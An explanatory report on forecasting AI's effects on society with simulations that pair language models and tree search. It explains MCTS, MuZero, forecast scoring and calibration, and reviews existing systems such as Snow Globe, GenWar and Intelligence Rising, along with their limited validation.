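# Forecasting the effects of AI with simulations that combine language models and tree search, and how to validate them

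## The parts of such a simulation

Simulation-based forecasting estimates how AI will affect societies, economies and politics by simulating the future many times. It combines a language model with a tree search. The language model, a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next, supplies knowledge of how events tend to follow one another. The tree search branches from the present situation through possible actions and responses, and determines which chains of events get more computing time. Analysts read the results as probabilities or as a comparison between laws.

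Tree search was developed for board games, where everyone knows the rules and the final position determines who won. Much of the difficulty in applying it to politics comes from the lack of a rulebook and from disagreements, which can last for years, about who won. These problems affect even the method's basic vocabulary.

### Forecasts, scenarios and simulations

A forecast assigns a probability to a statement that later events will show to be true or false. A scenario is a story about how the future might go, with or without a probability attached. Adding detail to a scenario makes it more vivid but less likely, because each added detail also has to come true. A simulation generates scenarios from a starting situation and rules for what can happen next, and the user can run it as many times as time allows. Each run produces one scenario, and the share of runs in which an event happens is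 a forecast for that event.

For example, a simulation might forecast whether a country's government will restrict the release of advanced AI models within twelve months of a company releasing a model clearly stronger than any before it. "Restrict" here means a binding order or law that delays, limits or withdraws such models. A voluntary promise by the company or its own decision to withdraw the model does not count.

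A person or a language model can answer this question without a simulation, by reading the news and estimating a probability, such as 20%. This direct forecast takes almost no effort, so a simulation has to be more accurate or offer something the forecast lacks, such as an account of which events lead to a restriction.

### States, actions and rollouts

The standard terms come from the mathematics of sequential decisions. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods* (Browne, Powley and colleagues, 2012) sets out that mathematics in the form most of the search literature uses. The terms apply to the release question as follows.

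- A state is a description of the situation at one moment: which models are on the market, what incidents have occurred, which bills are before parliament, how the public feels.
- An action is something an actor can do in that state. In a given month the government might wait, open an inquiry, ask for voluntary testing or issue an order. The company might carry on, add safeguards, lobby or pull the model.
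- A transition is one step from a state to the next. It usually involves chance. After a month of waiting there may be a 5% chance that criminals use the model in a serious attack, and a 95% chance that nothing much happens.
- A policy is a rule giving the probability that an actor takes each action in a given state. A cautious cabinet might have a 2% chance of issuing an order in a quiet month and a 40% chance after an attack.
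- A reward is a number that records how good a result is for one actor. For the government it could be a score between 0 and 1 at the end of the twelve months.
- A rollout is a chain of simulated steps in which each step starts from the last one's predicted result. Here it has twelve steps, one for each month.

The value of a state is the total reward an actor can expect from that state onward. A world model is anything that takes a state and an action or event and returns the next state.

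To get a forecast from the simulation, an analyst runs, say, 1,000 rollouts and counts the ones that contain a restriction. If 230 do, the forecast is 23%, with a sampling error of a little over one percentage point. More rollouts reduce the sampling error but not the errors in the transitions or the policies, which add up over the steps. For example, if the chance of an order is 2% in every month, the chance over the year is 21.5%. Raising the monthly chance to 3% raises the yearly figure to 30.6%, so an error of one percentage point per month becomes an error of about nine points over the year.

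The set-up also assumes that the actors can see the state, but real ministers do not know what a company has in its laboratory. Browne and colleagues describe an extension for hidden information, which adds a rule for what an actor observes in each state.

### Monte Carlo tree search

With four options a month for the government and four for the company, the twelve months allow about 281 trillion possible sequences of actions, most of which make little sense. Plain rollouts spread their samples thinly across these sequences. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) concentrates its samples on branches that look promising or that it has rarely tried. It builds a tree from the present state, which is the root, by repeating four steps.

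1. Selection. Starting at the root, the program moves down through the part of the tree that already exists, choosing one branch at each state, until it comes to a state with an action it has not yet tried.
2. Expansion. It adds that action to the tree, together with the state that follows from it.
3. Simulation. From the new state it runs a rollout to the end, using some cheap policy. In the simplest version the actors choose at random.
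4. Backing up, also called backpropagation. The program takes the reward at the end of the rollout back up the path to the root. At every state on the way it adds one to the number of visits and updates the average reward.

When a simulation has several actors, each reward is a list with one entry per actor, and the search chooses at each state using the entry for the actor whose turn it is. For example, when it is the government's turn, the search compares branches by how good they are for the government, not for the company.

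Everything depends on how the first step chooses. The usual rule is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". It gives each branch the score

average value + c × √(ln N / n)

and takes the branch with the highest. N is the number of visits to the state where the choice arises, n is the number of those visits that went down this branch, ln is the natural logarithm and c is a constant. The first term favours branches that have done well. The second is large for branches with few visits, and it creeps up whenever the program visits a rival instead. A branch with no visits has an infinite score, so the program tries every action once before it repeats any.

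Take a government with two options, A (ask for voluntary testing) and B (issue an order), and let c be 1.41. After ten visits A has had seven, with an average value of 0.6, and B has had three, with an average of 0.5. A scores 0.6 + 1.41 × √(2.303 / 7) = 1.41. B scores 0.5 + 1.41 × √(2.303 / 3) = 1.74. The program explores B next, although A has the better record. Suppose the next rollouts through B go badly and each returns a reward of 0:

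| Total visits | A: visits, average | A: score | B: visits, average | B: score | Explored next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7, 0.60 | 1.41 | 3, 0.50 | 1.74 | B |
| 11 | 7, 0.60 | 1.43 | 4, 0.375 | 1.47 | B |
| 12 | 7, 0.60 | 1.44 | 5, 0.30 | 1.29 | A |

The search goes back to A only after two bad results from B. It can still return to B later, because B's score will rise again as A collects visits.

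The rule comes from a problem in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide the plays between the machine that has paid best so far and those the gambler has tried little. In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, treated every state in the tree as such a row of machines. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, their analysis gives c = √2, or about 1.41. For a tree several steps deep, their theorem multiplies the second term by the depth. In practice, programmers tune c to the problem. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the probability of picking a wrong first action falls to zero as the number of passes grows. In their tests on artificial game trees, UCT converged on the correct move, while a program that sampled all moves equally often still had a substantial error rate.

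"Correct" in that theorem means correct according to the model the programmer supplied. If the transitions are wrong, a longer search converges more firmly on the wrong answer. Browne and colleagues cite work finding that UCT also does poorly where many states lead to a loss within a few moves, as in chess, because a search that samples selectively can miss the one reply that matters.

When time runs out, the program recommends an action at the root, usually the one with the most visits or the best average result. MCTS was originally designed to choose good actions, so it needs further changes to predict what others will choose.

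### From AlphaZero to MuZero

Random rollouts are a crude way to judge a position. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, replaced them with a neural network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The probabilities steer the selection step towards plausible moves, and the estimate replaces the rollout. AlphaZero learned both by playing against itself, starting from random play. After each game, training adjusted the network so that its estimates came closer to the actual result and its move probabilities came closer to the moves that the search had favoured.

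Within 24 hours of training, AlphaZero played chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level. It lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It made up for a search almost a thousand times smaller by better selecting which positions to examine. Researchers hope language models can do the same for forecasting, since a model trained on a great deal of text about how governments behave might steer a search away from the trillions of implausible sequences of actions.

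But AlphaZero was given the rules of the game, which its search used to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and tell when the game was over. Forecasters have no such rules for how cabinets respond to AI releases.

MuZero, DeepMind's successor program, learned a substitute for the rules from experience. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three learned functions. The representation function, h, turns the observations so far (board positions, or frames of a video game) into a hidden state, a block of numbers with no fixed meaning. The dynamics function, g, takes a hidden state and an action and returns the next hidden state and a reward. The prediction function, f, takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value. The search applies h once, at the root, then moves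 through the tree with g and f, without consulting the real game.

Training uses stretches of recorded play. The program encodes the situation at some moment with h, then applies g five times, feeding in the actions the player actually took. At each step it compares three predictions with the record: the reward with the reward received, the value with how the game went on, and the policy with the moves the search preferred at that point. Training minimises only these three errors and a standard penalty that keeps the network's weights small. The transition has no target of its own, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes. MuZero therefore never has to predict the next observation, and its hidden state need not match the true state of the game or hold enough information to redraw the screen.

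This was enough to match AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go without being given the rules, and to set a new record on a standard benchmark of 57 Atari games.

### Why a model that wins games can fail a forecaster

A player needs to know which action is best, so its model can treat two situations as the same if they offer the same rewards and call for the same moves. Leaving out details that don't affect the rewards or moves gives the model more capacity for those that do. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of including such details by training a version of MuZero to reconstruct its observations as well. The model became slightly more accurate, and its behaviour stayed much the same.

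Such a model could be trained to plan for the company in the release question, with revenue as the reward. In one future, the government orders the company's AI model off the market. In another, the company withdraws it after an embarrassing incident. If both futures reduce revenue by the same amount and call for the same next steps, training does not push the planning model to distinguish them, even though the answer to the release question is yes in the first and no in the second.

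One solution, in theory, is to set the reward to 1 if a restriction occurs and 0 if it does not. The value of the present state is then exactly the probability of a restriction, provided every actor follows its real policy. But such a model estimates only this probability and cannot show how the restriction came about. It would also need a lot of training data. MuZero set its record on the Atari games after training on 20 billion frames of play, and there have been only a handful of major AI releases.

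The values are not always reliable either. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained dozens of MuZero programs on three small tasks (balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and the Atari game Breakout) and compared the learned models with the real rules. Predictions one or two steps ahead were close to perfect. The errors grew steadily with the number of steps, even for the actions the program usually took, and were larger for sequences of actions it seldom took. The researchers then removed the learned move probabilities from the search, so that it was no longer steered towards the program's usual moves. This search worked with the real rules, but with the learned model it did much worse at balancing the pole and failed completely on the other two tasks.

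The original results for Go seem to conflict with this. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero performed as well as a search using the real rules, even with up to ten seconds of search per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. Both findings can hold if the move probabilities keep the search to positions where the model is accurate, which is the explanation He and colleagues favour. They tested a single algorithm on tasks without chance events, so their numbers do not carry over to politics. The pattern is still a problem for forecasters, because they most want to know about things governments have not done before, such as passing a new kind of law, and a model trained on past behaviour has the least evidence about those.

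Chance is a further problem because MuZero's dynamics function predicts only one next state for each action. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proved that, for one-step predictions, a single next state can be enough to get values right. It also proved that a model that does produce a spread of outcomes learns too narrow a spread when trained with the same kind of signal.

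For example, suppose half of all major releases lead to a restriction (value 1) and half do not (value 0). Training draws one outcome from the model and one from reality and penalises the squared difference between their values. A model that reproduces the even split is wrong half the time, so its average penalty is 0.5. A model that always predicts an in-between state with value 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 every time. Minimising the penalty therefore selects the second model, even though the state it predicts never occurs. Voelcker and colleagues correct for this by estimating the model's own spread from repeated samples and subtracting it from the penalty.

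A forecaster's world model has to return states that people can read and check, and each kind of state has to come up about as often as it would in reality. A language model can at least describe the next situation in words.

### Scoring the forecasts

Once the twelve months are over, the forecast can be scored. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the restriction is imposed and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is not. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

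Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 90% has a worse expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Because the event itself is uncertain, no forecaster can do better than 0.21 on average. One outcome is therefore very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, and useful comparisons need many questions.

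Some questions are about a quantity, such as how many weeks a government order will delay the next model if one is issued. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) can score a forecast that gives a probability distribution over the possible delays. For every possible number of weeks x, the forecast probability that the delay is x or less is compared with what happened (1 if the delay was x or less, 0 if it was longer), and the difference is squared. The CRPS is the sum of these squares over all x, which is the same as adding up the Brier scores for every possible cut-off.

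If the forecast gives even odds to delays of 4 and 12 weeks, and the actual delay is 5 weeks, the CRPS is 2 weeks. The forecast probability is 0.5 for cut-offs between 4 and 12 weeks, so the squared difference is 0.25 throughout that 8-week range and zero elsewhere, which gives 8 × 0.25 = 2. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS is the absolute difference between that number and the outcome, so a prediction of 8 weeks, the average of 4 and 12, would have scored 3 weeks.

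*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of language models forecasting the course of a computer strategy game, uses both scores. One question is whether the Romans' treasury will be larger at turn 180 than at turn 60, and the study scores the answer with the Brier score. A matching question is how large the treasury will be. The model answers with five points along a distribution, which the study scores with the CRPS.

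This report distinguishes fitting from calibration, though many modellers call both "calibration". Fitting means adjusting a simulation's settings until it reproduces past data. For example, an analyst can adjust how strongly a simulated cabinet reacts to an incident until runs that start from past releases end in restrictions about as often as the real releases did. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. (Voelcker and colleagues use "calibrated" in another sense, for a training penalty that is lowest for the right model.) Fitting does not guarantee calibration, because an analyst with enough settings to adjust can make a simulation reproduce any ten past cases, and its 90% forecasts about new cases may still come true only 60% of the time.

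Calibration does not guarantee a useful forecast either. If a fifth of major releases lead to a restriction, a forecaster who always answers 20% is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16, without having looked at any of the cases. Another forecaster gives 60% to the riskiest fifth of releases and 10% to the rest, and restrictions follow at those rates. That forecaster is equally well calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.12.

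## What has been proposed and what is in use

An organisation might build such a simulation to predict an event, compare public policies, or find possibilities its planners have overlooked. These uses need different kinds of accuracy. Most systems in use help people explore or rehearse a crisis, and their makers have published little evidence that the systems can predict one.

### What each use demands

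Prediction is the most demanding use of these simulations. Their probabilities have to be calibrated and more accurate than a direct forecast from a language model. That is difficult, since *Design sketches* (2026), a set of proposals from the research organisation Forethought, rates current automated forecasters as comparable to strong human ones.

When comparing two policies, the difference between the probabilities matters more than their level. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether requiring companies to report serious incidents within three days would reduce the chance of a major AI-assisted crime. The crime occurs in 23% of 1,000 rollouts without the law and 20% of 1,000 rollouts with it. If the simulation overstates the risk by 50% in both sets, the true figures are about 15% and 13%, and the law still reduces the risk. But if simulated companies obey reporting laws more faithfully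 than real ones do, the error affects only the rollouts with the law and could account for the whole difference. Chance could also account for it, since the difference has a standard error of nearly two percentage points.

Analysts can't score a comparison of two simulated futures the way they score a forecast, because only one of those futures happens. At best, they can check whether the simulation reproduces independently measured effects of past laws.

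Finding overlooked possibilities is the least demanding use. A scenario only has to be possible and worth thinking about, and a person can judge that after reading it. If one simulated chain of events in a hundred exposes a gap in an emergency plan, the other 99 have only taken some time to read. The main danger is that the language model keeps writing the most familiar story and so produces few new possibilities. Forethought sees value in such a tool even without strong validation, on the grounds that scenario planning has always been about broadening people's thinking.

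### Explore Policy

The most ambitious proposal for simulating AI's effects comes from a project called Explore Policy. Jonas, Echo and colleagues, in *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society*, start from a complaint about existing forecasts. A figure such as "1.6% risk of catastrophe" gives a government no idea which conditions would lead to the catastrophe or which of them it could change. They want a simulation that returns a branching tree of storylines, with the condition that matters marked at each fork. It would have four parts:

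- Personas that draw on interviews with real people. The first version would place 200 to 400 of them in a virtual town for several simulated years.
- Chains of preconditions. One example runs from wider access to computing power, weak data protection and monopoly incentives to mass surveillance. A government that removes one of the conditions breaks the chain.
- A sandbox, in which the user adds a measure such as a universal basic income or a data law and watches who adapts and who resists.
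- A goal-directed search. The user names an outcome, such as AI controlling more than half of the world's computing power, and the program adjusts laws and behaviour until it finds ways to get there.

The last part is the closest to a tree search. Jonas and colleagues mention heuristic search, genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning as possible methods but do not choose one. They do not mention Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS).

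A search of this kind finds routes to an outcome but reveals little about how likely that outcome is. If the program steers 1,000 rollouts towards an AI takeover and 900 end in one, the 90% reflects how strongly the program steered them. To turn the routes into a probability, an analyst would have to weight each one by the chance that real governments and companies would take it. Jonas and colleagues expect clusters of plausible paths and do not promise precise probabilities. They warn that people might mistake compelling stories for predictions.

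Their case that the simulation is feasible rests on two episodes. In 2005 a programming error in the online game *World of Warcraft* let a disease spread among players' characters, and some players rushed to heal the sick while others spread the infection on purpose. In Smallville, a virtual town built by researchers at Stanford University, 25 language-model characters spread word of a party and five turned up. Because the first episode involved human players, it is evidence that people react to an epidemic in unexpected ways, but not that language models would react as people do. The second shows that language models can produce believable social behaviour over two simulated days, but neither episode tested a forecast.

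The proposal also contains sample results, which Jonas and colleagues say they made up to show what the output might look like. In these results, two societies of 5,000 people adopt AI, and their paths become fixed by the third year. The researchers plan to test the real simulation on historical cases, including the *World of Warcraft* epidemic.

### Forethought's scenario planner

Forethought sketches a more modest system, which language models could largely run today. A user describes a situation and a possible intervention, and the program then works through these steps:

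1. It fills in the missing details, asking the user to choose between options or to leave a detail open as something to vary.
2. It picks out the main actors and background forces, and researches them if necessary.
3. It moves forward in time. Language models decide what each actor does, as if playing a role-playing game, and a "game master" program judges what comes of those decisions.
4. It repeats the whole scenario hundreds of times.
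5. It looks for patterns across the runs and reports how often each outcome occurred, which events made the difference, and what might have happened under other interventions.

Every run starts from the beginning, and earlier runs don't guide later ones, so this is plain repeated sampling. Forethought lists an optional search for points where a small change could swing the outcome, and tree search could be used for this.

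The game master is the world model here, and Forethought identifies it as the weak point because any systematic bias in its judgements would affect every later step. For example, if the game master tends to let governments act faster after an accident than they really would, all the runs will overstate restrictions. Forethought suggests backtests, consistency checks and comparisons with expert judgement, but concedes that none of these fully distinguishes a scenario that captures real dynamics from one that is just a coherent story.

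The same proposals include a direct forecasting tool that answers questions about the future like a search engine. Forethought expects it to improve faster than the scenario planner, because developers can score its answers once the questions resolve. Good direct forecasts could inform the game master's judgements. The forecasting tool could also run scenarios when a situation has no close precedent, once experiments have shown that this improves its accuracy.

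### Other designs

A forecasting system could instead keep its knowledge of the world in a separate store of computer programs, probabilities and written assumptions that several forecasters can share. Other components would gather data, interview experts, write questions and produce the forecasts. In principle, the store is easy to test by checking whether the same language model forecasts better with it than without it. It is a world model only in a loose sense, because it holds facts and estimates for a forecaster to consult and need not simulate anything.

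One prediction is that the most capable AI systems will be generalisations of MuZero and Dreamer (another program that learns a world model and plans with it), perhaps with language models as components. Even if this is correct, such a system would still need evidence about how cabinets and parliaments behave before it could forecast what they will do.

Researchers have used language models to compare laws on AI. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) combines people's evaluations of each option, experts' estimates of its cost, and a language model's assessment of how far it would reduce perceived harm. In work of this kind, a model can write a scenario in which an AI system does damage and then rewrite it as though a law were in force. Perceived harm may differ a good deal from actual harm, so the method suits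 the purpose Barnett and colleagues give it, picking out the options that deserve more time and money.

*AI Agent Based Model* (2025) simulates society as a whole using an agent-based model, which represents many individual actors and computes the combined effect of their interactions. In the simulation, AI speeds up the growth of inequality and makes regulation harder. The paper supports this result by comparing it with the Industrial Revolution, but that is weak support because many different models could produce a resemblance to one past upheaval.

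### Snow Globe

The best-documented working system is Snow Globe, free software for playing wargames with language models. A wargame here is any exercise in which players make decisions in a realistic situation, whether or not it involves a war. Hogan and Brennen built Snow Globe at IQT Labs and described it in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024). IQT Labs is part of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies.

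Snow Globe keeps a written history of the game. On each turn, every player reads the history and states a plan. A player can be a person or a language model given a short description of a character. A language model called the "control" then combines the plans into an account of what happens over the next month or year, and the program adds that account to the history. In tree search terms, the history is the state, the plans are the actions, the control is the world model and a complete game is one rollout. Hogan and Brennen found that adding "Include unexpected consequences" to the control's instructions could make it produce events that no player had planned, such as unrest. When the control did badly, it usually repeated itself from turn to turn or made up plans for the players.

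One of their two demonstrations simulates HAIWIRE, an exercise in which players draw a card describing an AI incident and then further cards with complications. In the published example, a company's chess robot breaks the finger of a seven-year-old opponent, and employees are then furious that management has not kept them informed. A language model plays the management, which apologises, investigates and considers a recall. The simulation takes less than a minute on an ordinary graphics card, while a group of people may need twenty minutes or more. This could help a company rehearse its response, but it is not a forecast, because the events come from prepared cards and no rival or regulator responds to what the company does.

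The other demonstration is closer to forecasting. In it, language models play the leaders of two fictional countries that have nuclear weapons and dispute a province. Hogan and Brennen ran the game 20 times with each of three pairs of characters. War broke out in 1 of the 20 games when both leaders were "doves", in 4 when a dove faced a "hawk", and in 14 when both were hawks.

The trend is expected, since the hawks were instructed to pursue their aims even if that meant starting a war. It shows that the characters affect the story, which an earlier study with a more rigid game had cast doubt on. It is not evidence that a real hawkish leader would go to war as often. The samples are also too small to measure precisely how often even this particular program produces a war, since four wars in 20 games are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 8% to 42%. Hogan and Brennen themselves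 caution against giving the raw probabilities much credence.

The CIA has since used Snow Globe to study how intelligence officers work with AI assistants. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in April 2025 in which six people devised a response to a fictional crisis, each with an assistant such as a "Pacifist" or a "Strategist". The players gave the experience an average rating of 4.25 out of 5. Three-quarters said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered, which is modest evidence for the third use, finding overlooked possibilities. The fractions imply that only four of the six answered. Everyone who answered also agreed that the assistant "seemed accurate", but this measures their trust in the assistant rather than its accuracy.

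Brennan and colleagues noticed that Mistral 7B, a small language model, often steered Snow Globe games towards negotiation even when this contradicted the character it was playing, so the choice of model can change how often a simulated crisis ends in war. In-Q-Tel has also connected Snow Globe to a dataset of 496 historical crises to provide ready-made games, but the same cases could also be used to backtest forecasts.

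### GenWar and a world model made of physics

In Snow Globe, a language model determines what happens next. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a research centre that does much of its work for the US military, uses a conventional simulator for part of that job. The simulator, called the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM), calculates how weapons and other military equipment perform in a conflict. Normally an analyst writes a plan, codes it into AFSIM and studies the output. APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* describes an experiment in which a language model did the analyst's work. The team built a game with two friendly players and an enemy, each played by a person or a language model, and reported that it could set up a new scenario in under two weeks instead of months.

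GenWar Sim, which grew out of this work, lets a player type or speak an order in ordinary English. The program translates the order into AFSIM's format, AFSIM calculates the result, and the player receives it in about a minute, according to AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies*. A companion tool, GenWar TTX, supplies AI advisers and enemy leaders for discussion-based exercises. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) reports that its developers hope to run hundreds of games in a few days and look for patterns. The laboratory brought the tools together in its GenWar Lab and planned to open a dedicated facility in 2026.

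Players can also go back a turn and try a different move, so they can explore a tree of futures by hand. The published descriptions don't indicate that an algorithm chooses which branches to try.

Kevin Mather, who heads the lab, says in Army Times' *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025) that the AI players do not make optimal decisions and that the tools offer "70% to 80% solutions" to help people learn faster. That figure is informal and does not come from an accuracy test. Mather told AFCEA that the lab was still investigating how well language models can replicate an adversary, which he said is a much harder question than how well they can play. Benjamin Jensen, a wargaming researcher in Washington, told Army Times that developers had not sufficiently tested the commonly used models on strategy and statecraft.

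For forecasts about AI, the division of labour in GenWar Sim is more useful than the simulator itself. Physics models can calculate whether a missile reaches its target but not whether a cabinet orders the launch, and questions about AI laws depend almost entirely on decisions like the cabinet's. A comparable system for AI might use conventional models to calculate chip supplies or electricity demand and leave political choices to language models. It would still have no simulator for those political choices, which most need checking.

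### Military trials

A small NATO experiment shows why rules outside the language model can help. In November 2025 the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway had AI play an entire wargame by itself. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that the story was coherent but the AI made critical errors in following the game's procedures. A reader who saw only the story would have had little reason to suspect these errors. In the second phase, people played alongside the AI, which explained the rules well but carried them out poorly. In the third, the organisers rewrote the rules in a structured format, and the AI followed them much better.

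In the same month, the National Security Institute at George Mason University set defence attachés from NATO countries against an AI adversary in an imaginary Arctic crisis. The institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes the game as a test of whether an off-the-shelf AI system, with a little preparation, could credibly behave like a state. Credibility to experts is worth testing, but an AI opponent that convinces experienced players may still choose differently from the real government. Whether model players resemble human leaders is in dispute. War on the Rocks (2026) published an argument that such games show how language models behave but reveal little about nuclear crises under human control. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with AI players and concluded that nobody yet knows where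 the escalation in such games comes from.

The Pentagon is investing in AI-aided simulations and wargames. In March 2025 it hired Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a prototype that is meant to combine language models, simulations and wargames for military planners, according to Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025). In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon called for faster development of AI-aided simulations and made a simulation engine named Ender's Foundry one of its flagship projects, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. In August 2026 the company Code Metal won an $80 million deal to modernise wargaming, according to Fortune. The US Air Force has moved its system, WarMatrix, from development into use. Air Force Reserve Command describes a game in which WarMatrix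 combined physics-based models with human judgement over more than six moves, each representing 24 hours.

The Air Force has asked suppliers for software that can run up to 10,000 simulations for every decision, according to *Air Force wants to transform its wargames with AI* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The magazine calls this a Monte Carlo simulation, which is different from Monte Carlo tree search. Simulating one decision 10,000 times shows how likely each possible result is, with a sampling error of at most half a percentage point. A tree search would use the early runs to choose which decisions to simulate further.

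### Foresight teams and simulated customers

Outside the military, people who plan for the future professionally mostly use AI to scan for new developments and summarise material. *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (World Economic Forum, 2025) reports a mid-2025 survey of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries by the Forum and the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries. Two-thirds used AI in their work, typically for these tasks. Asked about its benefits, 39% named saving time and only 10% named developing scenarios. Their most prominent worry was whether they could trust the output. A few teams had built AI agents that continuously collect and analyse information, but this falls well short of simulating what happens next.

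Businesses can buy simulated populations. The researchers behind Smallville founded Simile, which creates digital twins of individuals so that companies can test a product or a message before launching it. Simile raised $100 million in February 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *AI digital twin startup Simile raises $100M in funding*, 2026). It has since announced more than $200 million in funding at a valuation of $2 billion, according to Bain Capital Ventures, one of its investors. Its customers include the pharmacy chain CVS and the polling company Gallup.

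Simile also claims to predict eight of the ten questions that financial analysts will ask on a company's earnings call, according to TBPN Digest's *Simile raises $100M from Index to build society-scale AI simulations* (2026). The claim is hard to assess without a baseline. Analysts ask about profit margins and next year's outlook on almost every call, so a list of last quarter's questions might do nearly as well. The result also depends on how closely a predicted question must match the real one. Simile's founders have published tests of how well their personas reproduce people's survey answers, but accuracy on surveys does not establish that the personas can predict elections or laws.

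### People playing out the AI race

Intelligence Rising is a game about the development of AI, a subject that most of these systems leave out, and people play all the parts. Teams represent governments, such as those of the United States and China, and technology companies competing to develop AI that would transform the world. A technology tree sets out how AI can advance, and dice decide some outcomes. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, which lasted almost 200 hours in total.

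Some storylines recurred. Players constantly stole each other's AI models and research secrets. Governments made policy slowly and mostly in reaction to events, and companies sided with their home countries. Blocs that were losing the race sometimes used force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate.

These patterns can suggest hypotheses, but they aren't reliable estimates of how often such events would happen in reality. All 43 games shared a basic design, so a storyline may recur because the rules encourage it. The players were mostly young, well-educated and affluent, and from Europe and North America, and even Americans found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties. The findings come from the memories of three facilitators who also helped design the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge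 most of these limits.

The game's designers made AI advance faster than they expected, partly so that players would take rapid progress seriously and partly so that world politics would still look familiar at the end. By 2024 this timetable had proved more accurate than their own estimates. Since the designers had not believed the timetable themselves, its accuracy is better evidence that people had badly underestimated AI than that the game could predict its progress. The designers had also focused on large companies and given no main role to start-ups, which went on to develop much of the most innovative AI.

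Human games are slow. Intelligence Rising was played 43 times in nearly four years, while GenWar's developers hope to run hundreds of games in days. But one purpose of Intelligence Rising is to make players aware of the risks of AI, and its facilitators report large changes in some players' beliefs. A game played entirely by language models cannot serve that purpose because it has no human players.

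People can also compare public policies without a game. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, asked professional forecasters and subject experts to assess which measures would most reduce the risk from misaligned AI. The participants worked from four possible states of the world in 2030. An organisation that needs an answer soon could do the same, and a simulation would have to improve on the result to justify its cost.

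### The missing combination

The table sorts the main systems by four features. A "separate world model" means software or written rules, outside the language model, that determine what happens next.

| System | Language model | Separate world model | Tree search | Published accuracy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore Policy (proposed) | Yes | Not specified | Goal-directed search, method undecided | None yet; historical cases planned |
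| Forethought's scenario planner (proposed) | Yes | Optional, for parts of a scenario | No, repeated runs | None yet; backtests suggested |
| Snow Globe | Yes | No | No, repeated runs | None for forecasts |
| GenWar Sim | Yes | Yes, AFSIM | None described | None found |
| NATO pilot | Yes | Written game rules | None described | Rule-following only |
| Simile | Yes | None described | None described | Survey answers |
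| Intelligence Rising | No, people play | Rules, technology tree and dice | No | None |

A brief search of the web and research papers in late 2026 found no published system that uses all four features to forecast the effects of AI, and no proposal that mentions both language models and tree search for that purpose. The search may have missed recent work, and it could not cover classified or private systems.

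The closest match found was *ForecastAgentSearch* (Cai, 2026), a design for forecasting political and military events. It treats forecasting as a search through a collection of specialised AI experts, which the program ranks and combines for each question. A tree search over futures would instead branch on what a government might do next.

The gap may exist partly because the two methods suit different games. Tree search relies on the fixed moves and clear scores of board games, whereas Snow Globe's players can propose anything they can put into words. A builder could combine the methods by using a language model to generate a handful of likely moves each turn and searching only among those. The forecast could then include only the generated moves, so if the model never generated a binding government order, no number of rollouts would produce one.

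## Building the model of how events follow one another

In both Snow Globe and the scenario planner that Forethought proposed, a language model determines what happens next. A builder can get a world model from a language model in three ways. The language model can predict the next state itself, it can write a program that calculates the next state, or several language-model agents can play the actors while another narrates the results of their decisions.

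*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) surveys world models whose states are text. It favours code where events follow fixed rules that a programmer could write down, as in a game, and a language model where events depend on broad knowledge of the world. Forecasts about AI involve both kinds of event. For example, a bill passes through fixed stages, but no rule determines whether a minister introduces one.

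### Predicting the next state directly

The quickest method is to describe a situation and an action to a language model and ask what happens next. This needs no written rules and covers anything people can put into words. But a plausible answer may be wrong, and most questions about society have no regular record to check it against.

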